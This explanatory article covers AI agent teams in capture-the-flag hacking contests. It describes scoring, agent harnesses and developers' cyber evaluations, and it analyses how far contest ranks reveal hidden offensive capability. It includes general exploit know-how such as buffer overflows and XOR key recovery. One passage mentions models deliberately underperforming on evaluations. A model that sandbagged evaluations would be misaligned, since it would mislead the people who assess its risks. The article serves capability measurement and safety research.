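# AI agent teams competing against human hackers in capture-the-flag contests

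## Capture-the-flag contests and the AI teams that enter them

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a hacking competition in which teams score by finding a secret string of text, the flag, that the organisers have hidden in something such as a program, a website or an encrypted message. The DEF CON security conference has hosted the best-known contest since 1996, and organisers now hold hundreds a year, most of them online and most lasting from one to a few days. The players were people for nearly all of that history, but since early 2025 AI companies, security firms, research groups and hobbyists have also entered AI agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to run next.

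### Flags, categories and points

A flag is usually text that nobody could guess inside a fixed wrapper, such as flag{...}. A player who finds one knows they have solved the challenge, and a server can check the answer without a judge, according to *CTF Events*, a survey by Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

Almost all contests include the same five categories of challenge. In a web challenge, the target is a website, and the player might get the flag by typing a database command into a search box that passes its input straight to the database. In cryptography, the player gets an encrypted message, or access to a server that encrypts things badly, and looks for the weakness in the scheme. In reverse engineering, the player gets a compiled program without its source code and works out what the machine instructions do to recover the flag.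 Binary exploitation (players write "pwn", from "own") also involves a compiled program, but this one runs on the organisers' server and the player has to hijack it, for instance by sending more data than its memory buffer can hold. In forensics, the player extracts the flag from a damaged file or a recording of network traffic. Most contests also have a miscellaneous category.

The usual format is called jeopardy, after the American quiz show. Teams solve a fixed set of separate challenges in any order. Each challenge consists of files to download, a server to attack, or both, and teams cannot interfere with each other.

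Some organisers fix the points in advance. Many prefer dynamic scoring, under which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a challenge opens at 500 points, drops by 10 with every solve after the first and stops falling at 100. With n solvers it is worth

max(100, 500 − 10(n − 1)).

With dynamic scoring, a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it, for example 490 each for two solvers and 100 each for sixty. In many contests the final value applies to everyone, so a team that solves a challenge on the first morning loses points as others solve it. The number of solvers is a reasonable measure of difficulty, but using it makes a team's score depend on which other teams enter. If many AI teams solve the same moderately difficult challenges, those challenges become worth less to every human team. Some organisers also give bonus points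 for "first blood", the first solve of a challenge.

When the challenges are easy, many teams solve the same number, and speed decides their ranking. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe AI vs. Humans, a contest that their group, Palisade Research, organised with the training platform Hack The Box. It ranked tied teams by speed, so a team that started late lost places even if it solved just as many challenges.

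A few contests score more than the number of challenges solved. Xi, Shao and colleagues ran a student contest for AI-assisted solving at CSAW, a long-standing cybersecurity event, and describe it in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026). Their 2025 rubric gave 50% of the marks for creativity, 30% for challenges solved and 20% for the presentation, so a win is fairly weak evidence that a team is good at solving challenges.

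Attack-and-defence is the older format. Each team runs a copy of the same flawed service on its own server, breaks into the other teams' copies to steal flags, and repairs its own copy so that others can't steal its flags. According to Debono's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, scoring runs in short rounds, or ticks, and a team's score in each tick depends on the flags it stole and on whether its own service was still up. The second condition stops teams from switching the service off. These events are expensive to build and riskier to run, so open contests seldom use the format. In king of the hill, a related format, teams submit a program or strategy that the organisers repeatedly run against the others. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), students only defend, looking after a network while the organisers' own hackers attack it.

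### One challenge, solved twice

Suppose the organisers post a cryptography challenge with two files. The first, `encrypt.py`, is a short script that XORs the flag with a secret five-letter key, repeating the key to cover the whole flag. XOR is an operation on bits that undoes itself, so if a XOR b gives c, then c XOR a gives b. The second file holds the encrypted flag, which begins with the bytes `0b 0d 11 0b 1e`. The organisers have announced that every flag starts with `flag{`.

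A person opens the script and notices the repeating key. She doesn't know the key, but the organisers published the first five characters of the message, which is exactly as many as she needs. She XORs the first encrypted byte, 0b, with 66, the code for the letter f, and gets 6d, the code for m. The next four bytes give a, p, l and e. "Maple" is a word, so the key is almost certainly right. She applies it to the rest of the message, reads flag{short_keys_repeat} and pastes that into the scoreboard. Someone who has used XOR before might need ten minutes.

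An agent does the same thing in a loop of text. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model the challenge description and a list of tools, such as a command line and a function for submitting flags. The model replies with a command to list the files. The harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far, and sends everything back. The model's next reply is a command to print encrypt.py. It then writes out a guess that the key repeats and can be recovered because the opening of the plaintext is public, along with a small program to test this. The program crashes because it treats the encrypted bytes as ordinary letters. The harness sends back the error message, the model writes a second version that converts the bytes first, and the output contains the flag. The model then calls the submission function, and the harness opens the next challenge. Some harnesses instead run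 this loop on every challenge at once.

One entrant to AI vs. Humans told Petrov and Volkov that most changes to the prompts served to stop the model from guessing flags by their likely meaning, make it inspect the files before choosing a strategy, or steer it towards tools it could use more easily.

### What an AI team consists of

An AI team has one or more models, a harness, a budget and some people, and all four vary enormously.

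*Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes a one-person entry to the AI-only side of NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest held in November 2025. The entry used models from four companies, starting with Grok 4.1 Fast, which was free, then moving to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and finishing with GPT-5.1 Codex. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the Spanish security firm Alias Robotics that used the firm's own model, alias1, and called other companies' models for support.

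The harness supplies tools, prompts, memory and retries. Alias Robotics spent about 500 developer hours on the one it brought to AI vs. Humans, while another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing software and Palisade ran an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt about CTFs. A missing tool can keep a model from attempting most of a contest's challenges. At a later contest, Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the challenges required working with outside machines, which Palisade's harness could not do. A harness can also lose information the model needs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a server that played an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, to anyone who logged on. The animation filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so the harness summarised the session for a fresh copy of the model, but the summary left out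 that the task was to log on to the server.

A team's budget includes money, machines and time. 0ca spread 36 challenges over six rented computers, used expensive models sparingly for fear of the bill, and later wished for one machine per challenge with several harnesses running side by side. Alias Robotics advertises that its product cuts the cost of a billion tokens (the small chunks of text by which AI companies charge) from $5,940 to $119, though this is the vendor's own figure. Debono, whose firm OtterSec sponsors contests, thinks that a jeopardy leaderboard in 2026 increasingly measures token budgets rather than skill. AI Village's *HalCTF*, an agents-only contest at DEF CON in August 2026, removed part of the difference in budgets by requiring every agent to use the same central model service, which left the harness as the main thing a team could improve.

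Human involvement varies between teams. During one contest, the Anthropic researcher who had launched Claude left to carry boxes into his new apartment. 0ca claims to have solved nothing by hand, but restarted agents that had given up, urged them to try other approaches, and worked through several challenges interactively with a model in a code editor, so it is unclear whether that entry counts as autonomous. Xi and colleagues sort entries into three levels, with a person steering the model, an agent working alone, or a mixture of the two, and they required conversation logs or agent records as proof. In attack-and-defence contests, one agent is rarely enough. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), each team runs two in parallel, one to break into the other side's machines and submit their flags by a web request, and the other to patch the team's own machines.

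### Developers' cyber evaluations

In a developer's cyber evaluation, the company behind a model, or its contractor, tests how much the model could help someone break into computers. Companies typically publish the results in a system card, a long document on a new model's abilities and risks. The test resembles a contest without opponents. Staff collect a set of tasks, put each one in an isolated container, connect the model to a harness, let it try each task several times and report the share it solved.

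Many of the tasks are CTF challenges, partly because a computer can grade thousands of attempts by checking whether each submitted flag is correct. The challenges also require several steps with real tools, which a multiple-choice security exam cannot test, and they don't put real servers at risk. There are many old challenges to draw on, some with records of how long people took to solve them. Hack The Box, for example, rates difficulty by the median participant's time from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag. Public collections such as InterCode-CTF, Cybench and NYU CTF Bench package past challenges so that any agent can attempt them. However, solutions to old challenges circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them.

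The set-up of an evaluation can change the result a lot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 omits the harness, the tokens and the cost behind its CTF results, and that some challenges took up to 30 attempts. They sell a rival product, but simple arithmetic supports their point about attempts. If a model solves a task on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Evaluators could therefore report that the model solves the task or that it usually fails, depending on whether they count any success in 30 tries or the success rate per try.

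Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and budget. Petrov and Volkov write that safety organisations typically do this work in-house, and they propose open contests as a cheap way to find capabilities that the in-house teams missed. That proposal is the reason for comparing contest placements with system cards.

### The contests in order

Two contests run by DARPA, the United States military's research agency, had no human players. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, autonomous programs played attack-and-defence against each other. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, teams built systems that found and patched software flaws under strict time limits.

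In the contests below, AI either faced the same challenges as people or competed only against other AI teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers NeuroGrid, which put AI and human teams in separate fields. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) covers a Hack The Box event in which human teams registered agents as members. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied people at a live event and separately gave four agents the same unreleased challenges. For the 2026 DEF CON qualifier, the calendar site CTFtime has the official listing, and CloudLabs' *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) is an account by a player on a joint Brazilian team of roughly 73 people. Team counts are the number of teams registered unless the table gives another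 basis.

| Date | Contest | Field | Format | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Feb and 28 Mar 2025 | Western Regional CCDC, qualifier and regional | College students; 28 teams, then 9 | Defence only | Anthropic |
| 7–17 Mar 2025 | PicoCTF | Aimed at high-school students; 10,460 teams | Jeopardy, 41 challenges | Anthropic |
| 14–16 Mar 2025 | AI vs. Humans | Open; 403 teams, people and agents together | Jeopardy, 20 challenges | Petrov and Volkov |
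| 21–26 Mar 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse | Open; 8,129 teams, with an AI track | Jeopardy, 62 challenges | Petrov and Volkov |
| 4 Apr 2025 | PlaidCTF | Expert level | Jeopardy | Anthropic |
| 12–14 Apr 2025 | DEF CON CTF Qualifier | Expert level | Jeopardy | Anthropic |
| 24–26 Jun 2025 | Airbnb's contest | Invited technology companies; about 180 teams | Fixed set of 30 challenges | Anthropic |
| 2025 | CSAW LLM CTF Attack | Students using AI, in three world regions | Fixed set, marked by rubric | Xi and colleagues |
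| 2025 | Dragos OT CTF | Over 1,200 teams; industrial systems | Jeopardy, 48 hours | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
| 14 Sep–16 Nov 2025 | UWSP Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | Jeopardy, 64 days | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
| 20–24 Nov 2025 | NeuroGrid | Separate fields; 1,337 human-only and 156 AI teams | Jeopardy, 36 challenges | Help Net Security, 0ca |
| Published Feb 2026 | On-site study | 41 people; four agents tested separately | Unreleased challenges | Tang and colleagues |
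| 22–24 May 2026 | DEF CON CTF Qualifier | Open registration | Jeopardy, plus king of the hill and live solving | CTFtime, CloudLabs |
| 2026 | Global Cyber Skills Benchmark | Human teams, 54 of them with agent accounts | Shared board of challenges | Help Net Security |
| Aug 2026 | HalCTF | Agents only | Decaying points, one shared model service | AI Village |

### Who runs them, who enters, and why

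Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training to companies, and its contests also serve as advertising. Its *AI vs Human* (2025) closes with an invitation to book a demo and promotes the platform as a place to test AI agents. After the 2026 benchmark, its chief executive said that human judgment and hands-on skill were becoming more important, a view that helps the company sell training. These commercial interests don't make the solve counts wrong, but the company also picks which comparisons reach the press.

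Universities run contests to teach and to attract students, and AI companies now help them. Anthropic paid for the high-school prizes at the University of California, Santa Barbara's 2026 contest, according to UCSB's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026*, and 16 of the 39 challenges in that division were "agentic". Players, mostly students, compete to learn, to earn bragging rights and sometimes to win money or a flight to a final. Sponsors like OtterSec recruit from among them.

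Anthropic says it enters contests to measure what Claude can do. A contest offers human opponents of known kinds, fresh problems and a deadline that leaves little time to improve the model. The company also gains publicity, but its list includes two contests in which Claude solved nothing, which makes the rest easier to believe. Alias Robotics has a stronger interest in a good rank because it is promoting its own agent. Its paper, which has "The World's Top AI Agent" in the title, reports both the team's best rank at any moment and its final rank, so readers have to check which one a claim is based on. Palisade organised a contest, entered it and analysed the results, and in its paper it argues for funding more contests of that kind.

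Some of the strongest AI teams may never have entered. Palisade asked nine startups that sell AI hacking tools to compete in AI vs. Humans, expecting them to want the marketing, but none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such firms either already have customers and do not need to prove themselves in public, or get their credibility elsewhere, for instance from rankings in bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of flaws in real software.

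## The argument from a contest placement to hidden capability

In March 2025 the best AI entry to AI vs. Humans finished in the top 5% of registered teams, and Petrov and Volkov base their case for open contests on results like this. They infer a level of skill from the rank, compare it with a number the developer published, and then draw a conclusion about attacks on real computers.

### Elicitation gaps and headroom

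Elicitation can include better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and having several copies of a model criticise each other, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The institute cites research estimating that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

Let S(m, e, T) be the share of the tasks T that model m solves under elicitation e, where e includes the harness, the number of attempts and the budget. If two groups test the same model on the same tasks, the elicitation gap between their results is

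S(m, e₂, T) − S(m, e₁, T).

Headroom is the difference between the best score any e could produce and the best published score. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would mean trying every e. Headroom is at least as large as a measured elicitation gap, provided that e₁ was the best published effort.

If the two groups used different models, the difference mixes elicitation with progress, because the newer model may be better. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, looked for this problem in 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. They distinguish three reasons why a published score may lag behind what AI can do: the researchers tested an old model, tested a cheaper sibling of the best one, or used weak or unreported settings. These effects are hard to separate, even for people trying to do so. In an illustration based on a software benchmark, they estimate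 that a system without a good scaffold (another word for harness) keeps only 53% of its score, but they note that the comparison also swaps Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A larger budget is a harder case because e includes attempts and money. A team that scores higher by making more attempts has found an elicitation gap, but it has found headroom only if the published results didn't already imply the higher score. For instance, a published success rate per attempt implies a score for any number of independent attempts.

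Luck can also look like hidden capability, especially when people look only at the winner. Suppose twenty teams enter the same model in equally good harnesses, and each has a 60% chance of solving each of 20 challenges. They would average 12 solves, but the best team would get about 16 by chance. The gap between that team's 16 and a developer's 12 would vanish at the next contest.

In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, uses "evals gap" to mean the shortfall between the evaluations that exist and the number and quality that rigorous safety claims would need. People sometimes use the term to mean the elicitation gap, but in Apollo's sense weak elicitation is only one part of it. The gap also includes tests that nobody has built yet and tests that only spot-check a risk. A hacking contest might help with coverage as well as elicitation,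 since it supplies fresh tasks and new people trying to solve them.

### Lower bounds

Solving a challenge proves that a model can do so at least sometimes in that harness, whereas failing proves only that the harness and number of attempts weren't enough. Even after a hundred failures, an outsider with a better idea could still get the model to solve the challenge, and further failures would not invalidate that success.

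In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company writes that it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It says it tests with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Contest teams usually can't get that version. A contest result above the published score doesn't contradict the claims of a developer that treats its score as a lower bound. The important questions are how far the published score fell short and whether the developer relied on it when deciding how to release the model.

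The asymmetry has limits in both directions. A success sets a lower bound on the capability of the whole system, and the model may have contributed little to it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine flaws in a program and searched for them with a very small model (1.2 billion parameters). Inside a pipeline with hand-written bug patterns, a prepared collection of exploits and automatic crash checks, the model found all nine. Without those components, it found none that produced a crash, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. The score of nine out of nine therefore mostly reflects the researchers' own work on the pipeline, which they had refined over five versions against that one program.

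Apollo Research concedes in a footnote that failing to find a capability is some evidence that the model lacks it, and a failure should count for more the harder people have tried. But evaluators have no agreed way to measure how hard they tried. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a case where failure does put an upper limit on what later users could get a model to do, which is when the developer has tested it with people and tools at least as dangerous as any of those users. That can work for a small, fixed group of users, but no developer can match the entire machine learning research community, which will keep inventing better scaffolds after a release.

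### The six premises

Petrov and Volkov do not lay their argument out step by step. Written out, the inference from a placement to hidden capability looks like this:

1. The rank shows skill above that of most competent human entrants.
2. The challenges were new, so the score reflects skill and not recall.
3. The AI system earned the score, not the people running it.
4. The developer's published evaluation of the same model reported less on comparable tasks.
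5. The shortfall came from weaker elicitation.
6. The skill carries over to attacks on real systems.

Conclusion: the model has offensive headroom that the developer did not report.

Premise 1 uses rank as a substitute for a direct comparison. Contest challenges differ from those in a system card, so human performance has to be the common scale. Running the contest's challenges through the developer's harness would make the two solve counts directly comparable, and the human entrants' performance would no longer matter. Contest entrants seldom have that harness, so the argument depends heavily on who the human entrants were.

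Premise 5 has the most alternative explanations. The developer might have scored the same behaviour more strictly, the winning team might have been lucky, or the developer's copy of the model might have refused requests that the contest team phrased more innocently. Models can also deliberately underperform on evaluations, as Riegler and colleagues note. Deliberate underperformance would also be a failure of elicitation, but a better harness might not fix it.

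In the conclusion, "did not report" could mean that the developer missed the capability or that it measured the capability and did not publish the result. Either would count as headroom as defined above, because the definition refers to published results. The policy responses differ, since better elicitation would help in the first case and disclosure rules in the second.

If premise 6 fails but the other five hold, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the developer's figures understate what the model can do on hacking puzzles. That would still be a good reason to doubt the developer's testing.

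### An invented contest

Suppose a system card reports that a model solves 4 of 20 challenges (20%), and a team that says it used "the developer's AI" then solves 15 of 20 (75%) in a contest. The apparent gap is 55 percentage points, or 11 challenges.

The team may have used the developer's next model, released after the card. If that newer model solves 14 of the contest's 20 challenges in the developer's own harness, the team's harness added one solve. Premise 4 then fails because the card's 20% figure is for the earlier model, and nearly all of the apparent headroom is improvement from one model to the next.

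Now suppose that the model was the same, but the team let it try each challenge twelve times and stopped at the first flag. The developer had run each of its own challenges 20 times and published the average over all runs. Its 20% came from one challenge that the model always solved, fifteen that it solved on one run in five, and four that it never solved, since (1 + 15 × 0.2)/20 = 20%. On challenges of the same difficulty, twelve independent tries each would be expected to give

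1 + 15 × (1 − 0.8¹²) ≈ 15 solves.

The team got exactly what the developer's own runs predict. Premise 5 is false here because the developer's elicitation was just as strong and only the scoring differed. If the developer had run each challenge only once, premise 5 would be true, but eleven more runs per challenge would close the gap, and the developer would have no clever harness to learn from.

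Easier tasks can produce the same numbers. Suppose the developer's set had 4 easy challenges and 16 hard ones, and the model solved all the easy ones and no hard ones. The contest had 14 easy challenges and 6 hard ones, and the model solved all the easy ones and one hard one. Premise 4 fails again, this time because the tasks were not comparable. The only difference in performance is one hard solve out of 6 against none out of 16. If every hard challenge were equally likely to be solved, a single success would be among the contest's six 27% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of hidden capability.

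With these numbers, the argument holds only if the same model, given the same number of tries at the same challenges, solves 4 in the developer's harness and 15 in the team's.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

Petrov and Volkov cite two episodes from 2024 that made it plausible that such gaps exist. The first began with *CyberSecEval 2*, in which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested whether language models could exploit flawed programs. They generated many of the programs at random so that no model could have memorised them. In the buffer overflow test, a short C program copied the model's input into a space too small for it. The model got half a point if its input spilled over and changed a nearby number, and a full point if the number landed in a required range. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models were unlikely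 to disrupt attack or defence.

In the original tests, the model saw the source code and had to reply at once with the input string, without writing out any reasoning or running anything. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that no human researcher works like that. They reran the tests in Project Naptime, a harness that gave the model a code browser, Python, a debugger and up to 16 steps per try, and automatically checked whether each attempt had succeeded. Their headline result was an increase in scores from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption, a test in which the model has to make a program crash.

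The buffer overflow figures describe the same model before and after. The memory corruption figures don't, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and the 0.24 presumably belongs to another model that Meta tested. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single try from 0.16 to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the programs had an easy crash that Meta hadn't intended, removed it and tested again. Their figures for GPT-4 Turbo allow a fairer comparison:

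| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, with error detector | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy crash removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows the gap is very large, and extra tries explain little of it. On memory corruption the gap is much smaller than the headline figure, and Naptime barely helped until the model had many tries. With the easy crash removed, 20 tries raised the score from 0.32 to 0.55, which is still a real elicitation gap.

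Other models improved less with the same harness. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows after 20 tries with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. This small gain doesn't show that the model had reached its limit. Glazunov and Brand were trying to elicit more capability, yet Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 on their first attempt. It reached 0.72 after they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

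### InterCode-CTF

In the second episode, *InterCode* (2023) turned 100 high-school-level picoCTF challenges into a benchmark. GPT-4 solved 40 of them, the reported 40%. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade later reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), using o1-preview to plan and GPT-4o to act, and 92% with GPT-4o alone. According to Petrov and Volkov, this took five weeks.

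The models were different. Petrov and Volkov attribute the 40% to GPT-4o, which did not exist in 2023, but Turtayev and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4. The tasks and the number of attempts also changed. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 challenges, most of which relied on web resources that were no longer available, and allowed five attempts at each of the remaining 85.

They also ran GPT-4o in a harness close to the original, which limited it to ten commands and cut each output to 500 characters. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt each (about 31%) and 43 with ten attempts (about 51%). In the final harness it solved 79 (about 93%) with only five attempts. The gap for the same model is about 42 points, which is smaller than the headline gap of 52 but still very large. The improvements were ordinary: a full history of commands, more turns, preinstalled tools, and a prompt that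 asked the model to write down its reasoning before each action.

Memorisation could account for part of the score, because the challenges had been public for a long time. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. They thought seven of these were easy, but suspected that some of the benchmark was in the training data. This weakens premise 2 for the 92%, but less so for the gap, since GPT-4o had the same training data in both harnesses.

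Turtayev and colleagues also compare their score with the 24 of 81 challenges that Google DeepMind reported for its own Gemini 1.0, and infer that earlier studies had not reached the models' full abilities. That doesn't follow for Gemini 1.0, because they never ran it. This matters because the larger argument is about developers underestimating their own models, and in both episodes the gaps between scores for the same model come from OpenAI and Google models in harnesses modelled on simple benchmark set-ups, which other groups had designed to compare many models cheaply. Turtayev and colleagues say that their results contradict OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, but they did not test the model on OpenAI's tasks, so they did not establish premise 4 for that model either.

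## What a rank or percentile in an open field measures

In the Naptime and InterCode-CTF work, researchers compared AI scores with each other. In Petrov and Volkov's two contests of March 2025, AI vs. Humans and Cyber Apocalypse, people also attempted the same challenges over the same days. Premise 1 relies on that comparison with people and assumes that a high rank proves more skill than most competent human entrants have. Whether a high rank proves this depends on how hard the challenges were, how long each entry played and who the human entrants were.

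### AI vs. Humans

Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges. Petrov and Volkov wanted to make it as easy as possible for AI teams to compete, so they used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that a team could solve on its own computer, and left out web, binary exploitation and forensics. CTFtime (2025) lists the difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium".

To set the difficulty, they ran React&Plan, Palisade's agent from the InterCode-CTF work, on older challenges in the Hack The Box style, and aimed for a level at which it would solve about half. In the contest it solved 14 of 20. An agent with an even chance on each of 20 independent challenges would solve 14 or more only about 6% of the time, so the challenges were probably easier for AI than they intended. Most of the other agents solved more. The table counts a team as active if it solved at least one challenge.

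| AI entry | Solved | Rank | Rank as share of 403 registered teams | Rank as share of 158 active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI (Alias Robotics) | 19 | 20 | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | 8.2% | 20.9% |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | 8.4% | 21.5% |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 16.4% | 41.8% |

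Petrov and Volkov put "top-5%" in their abstract and give the 13% figure later in the paper. Both are correct descriptions of 20th place.

These ranks are less informative than they seem because the best entrants solved nearly every challenge, so the challenges could no longer separate them. According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so CAI's 20th place was the best possible for an entry with 19 solves. Fourteen entries had 19 solves and were ranked by speed alone, from CAI in 20th to imperturbable in 33rd, with Cyagent next on 18. The 13-place gap between CAI and imperturbable, about 8% of the active field, therefore reflects only speed.

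Speed depended partly on things that have little to do with skill. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) attributes much of Claude's 30th place to starting 32 minutes late, and estimates that it would otherwise have come 22nd. Teams that solved all twenty challenges also got the same score, even if one could have solved ten harder challenges and another only just managed the twentieth.

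### Conflicting counts

Hack The Box writes that the AI teams competed against "403 human teams", but Palisade's count of 403 includes the AI teams, and only 158 of the 403 solved anything. *Skill or Shortcut*, CyLab Academy's white paper on AI in cybersecurity education, also places the top AI team just outside the top 20 "among 403 human teams". Anthropic counts 161 teams, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 163 in their paper on CAI's 2025 contests. Both numbers are so close to 158 that they must exclude the teams that solved nothing, though neither source explains the small difference. On any of these three lower counts, 20th place is the top 12% or 13%.

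Sources disagree on how many AI teams competed. Hack The Box reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 challenges, while Petrov and Volkov's table for Palisade lists seven agents, four of which solved 19. Anthropic says Claude came 30th overall and fourth of eight AI teams. The 30th-place team in Palisade's table, FCT, was the only entry from a frontier AI lab, so it is almost certainly Claude, but only two AI entries rank above it. All three accounts would agree if an eighth AI entry had solved 19 challenges and placed between 22nd and 29th.

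Palisade and Hack The Box rank CAI 20th, while the later paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ranks it 21st. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have finished 22nd overall and first among the AI teams had it started on time, which implies that CAI finished 22nd. This two-place discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

The later paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues incorrectly reports a 95% solve rate for AI teams and 71% for "top human teams". Nineteen human teams solved every challenge, and the seven agents in Palisade's table averaged 87%, because two of them solved only 14.

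### Cyber Apocalypse

Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse contest had 62 challenges in 11 categories in 2025. It attracted 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, and 3,994 of those teams solved at least one challenge. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest, but only Alias Robotics and Palisade took part, entering four agents in total.

| AI entry | Solved | Rank | Rank as share of 8,129 registered teams | Rank as share of 3,994 active teams |
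|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI (Alias Robotics) | 20 | 859 | 10.6% | 21.5% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | 30.7% | 62.5% |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 | 36.3% | 73.9% |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | 39.4% | 80.1% |

Petrov and Volkov round the best result to the top 10% of all teams and the top 21% of active ones. Rounded to the nearest whole number, the figures are 11% and 22%.

The results of the three Palisade entries mostly reflect a missing tool. Their harness could not work with outside machines, so they could not attempt about 41 of the 62 challenges, and the best of them solved 5 of the remaining 21 or so. Palisade's Claude Code entry had finished in the top 13% of active teams a week earlier, but this time it was in the bottom 40%.

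CAI's rank has a different problem, which is that CAI played for only a small part of the contest. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *CAI*, an earlier paper on the software, that they stopped it after three hours, when it was 22nd. The other teams had until 26 March, and CAI fell to 859th. (The later paper puts the time available at 72 hours, but the contest lasted five days.) CAI also stopped after three hours in AI vs. Humans, where it fell from 6th to 20th.

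Neither of CAI's ranks in Cyber Apocalypse is a fair comparison with human teams. The 859th place understates CAI because it compares three hours of play with up to five days. The 22nd place, taken after the first three hours, overstates CAI because it ranks CAI above every team that was asleep, at work or yet to start, and teams pacing themselves over five days had no reason to hurry. A fairer comparison would set CAI's first three hours against each human team's first three hours of play, but nobody has published one.

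CAI would probably have climbed higher in the rankings with more time, but it's unclear how far. In the Dragos contest later in 2025, a newer version scored 11,700 points in the first seven hours and 7,200 more by about hour 20, then got stuck on the remaining challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI outperformed an average of 99% of teams across five contests, a figure based on its peak ranks.

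Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that CAI captured 30 of 77 flags (39%) in Cyber Apocalypse, while Palisade's table has it solving 20 of 62 challenges (32%). Both figures are right because some challenges held more than one flag. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the 30 flags a clear improvement on the 19 that CAI captured a week earlier, but the earlier contest had only 20 flags, so no agent could have captured more than that.

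Rank depends on points, so teams with similar solve counts can also finish far apart. Patel, in *Hack The Box*, describes a human team that solved 19 challenges, one fewer than CAI, and finished 1,294th with 13,675 points. CAI earned 19,275 points from its 20 challenges and finished 435 places higher.

### Who fills an open field

Anyone could enter either contest, and Petrov and Volkov write that participants ranged from casual players to professionals. In Cyber Apocalypse, 4,135 teams (51%) solved nothing, as did 245 teams (61%) in AI vs. Humans. Some of these teams must have tried and failed, and others presumably signed up and never came back.

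The teams that solved something were often small or new. Cyber Apocalypse had an average of 2.3 players per team, so many people must have played alone or in pairs. *Cyber Apocalypse 2025 CTF (2025)*, a student's blog post, describes a team of four from an Indian technical institute that formed in January and finished 487th in March, 372 places above CAI. Strong teams had little reason to enter AI vs. Humans except curiosity and a share of a small prize pool. CTFtime, whose world ranking matters to serious players, gave the contest a rating weight of zero, and only ten teams marked themselves as interested on the site.

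All of this affects the percentile through one multiplication. If R teams register and A of them are active, then

rank / R = (rank / A) × (A / R).

The last factor is 158/403 = 0.39 for AI vs. Humans and 3,994/8,129 = 0.49 for Cyber Apocalypse. Counting idle accounts therefore turns "top 13%" into "top 5%" in the first contest and "top 22%" into "top 11%" in the second. In Cyber Apocalypse, solving one challenge guaranteed a place in the top half of registered teams. React&Plan solved 2 of 62, which puts it in the top 40% of registered teams but the bottom 20% of active ones.

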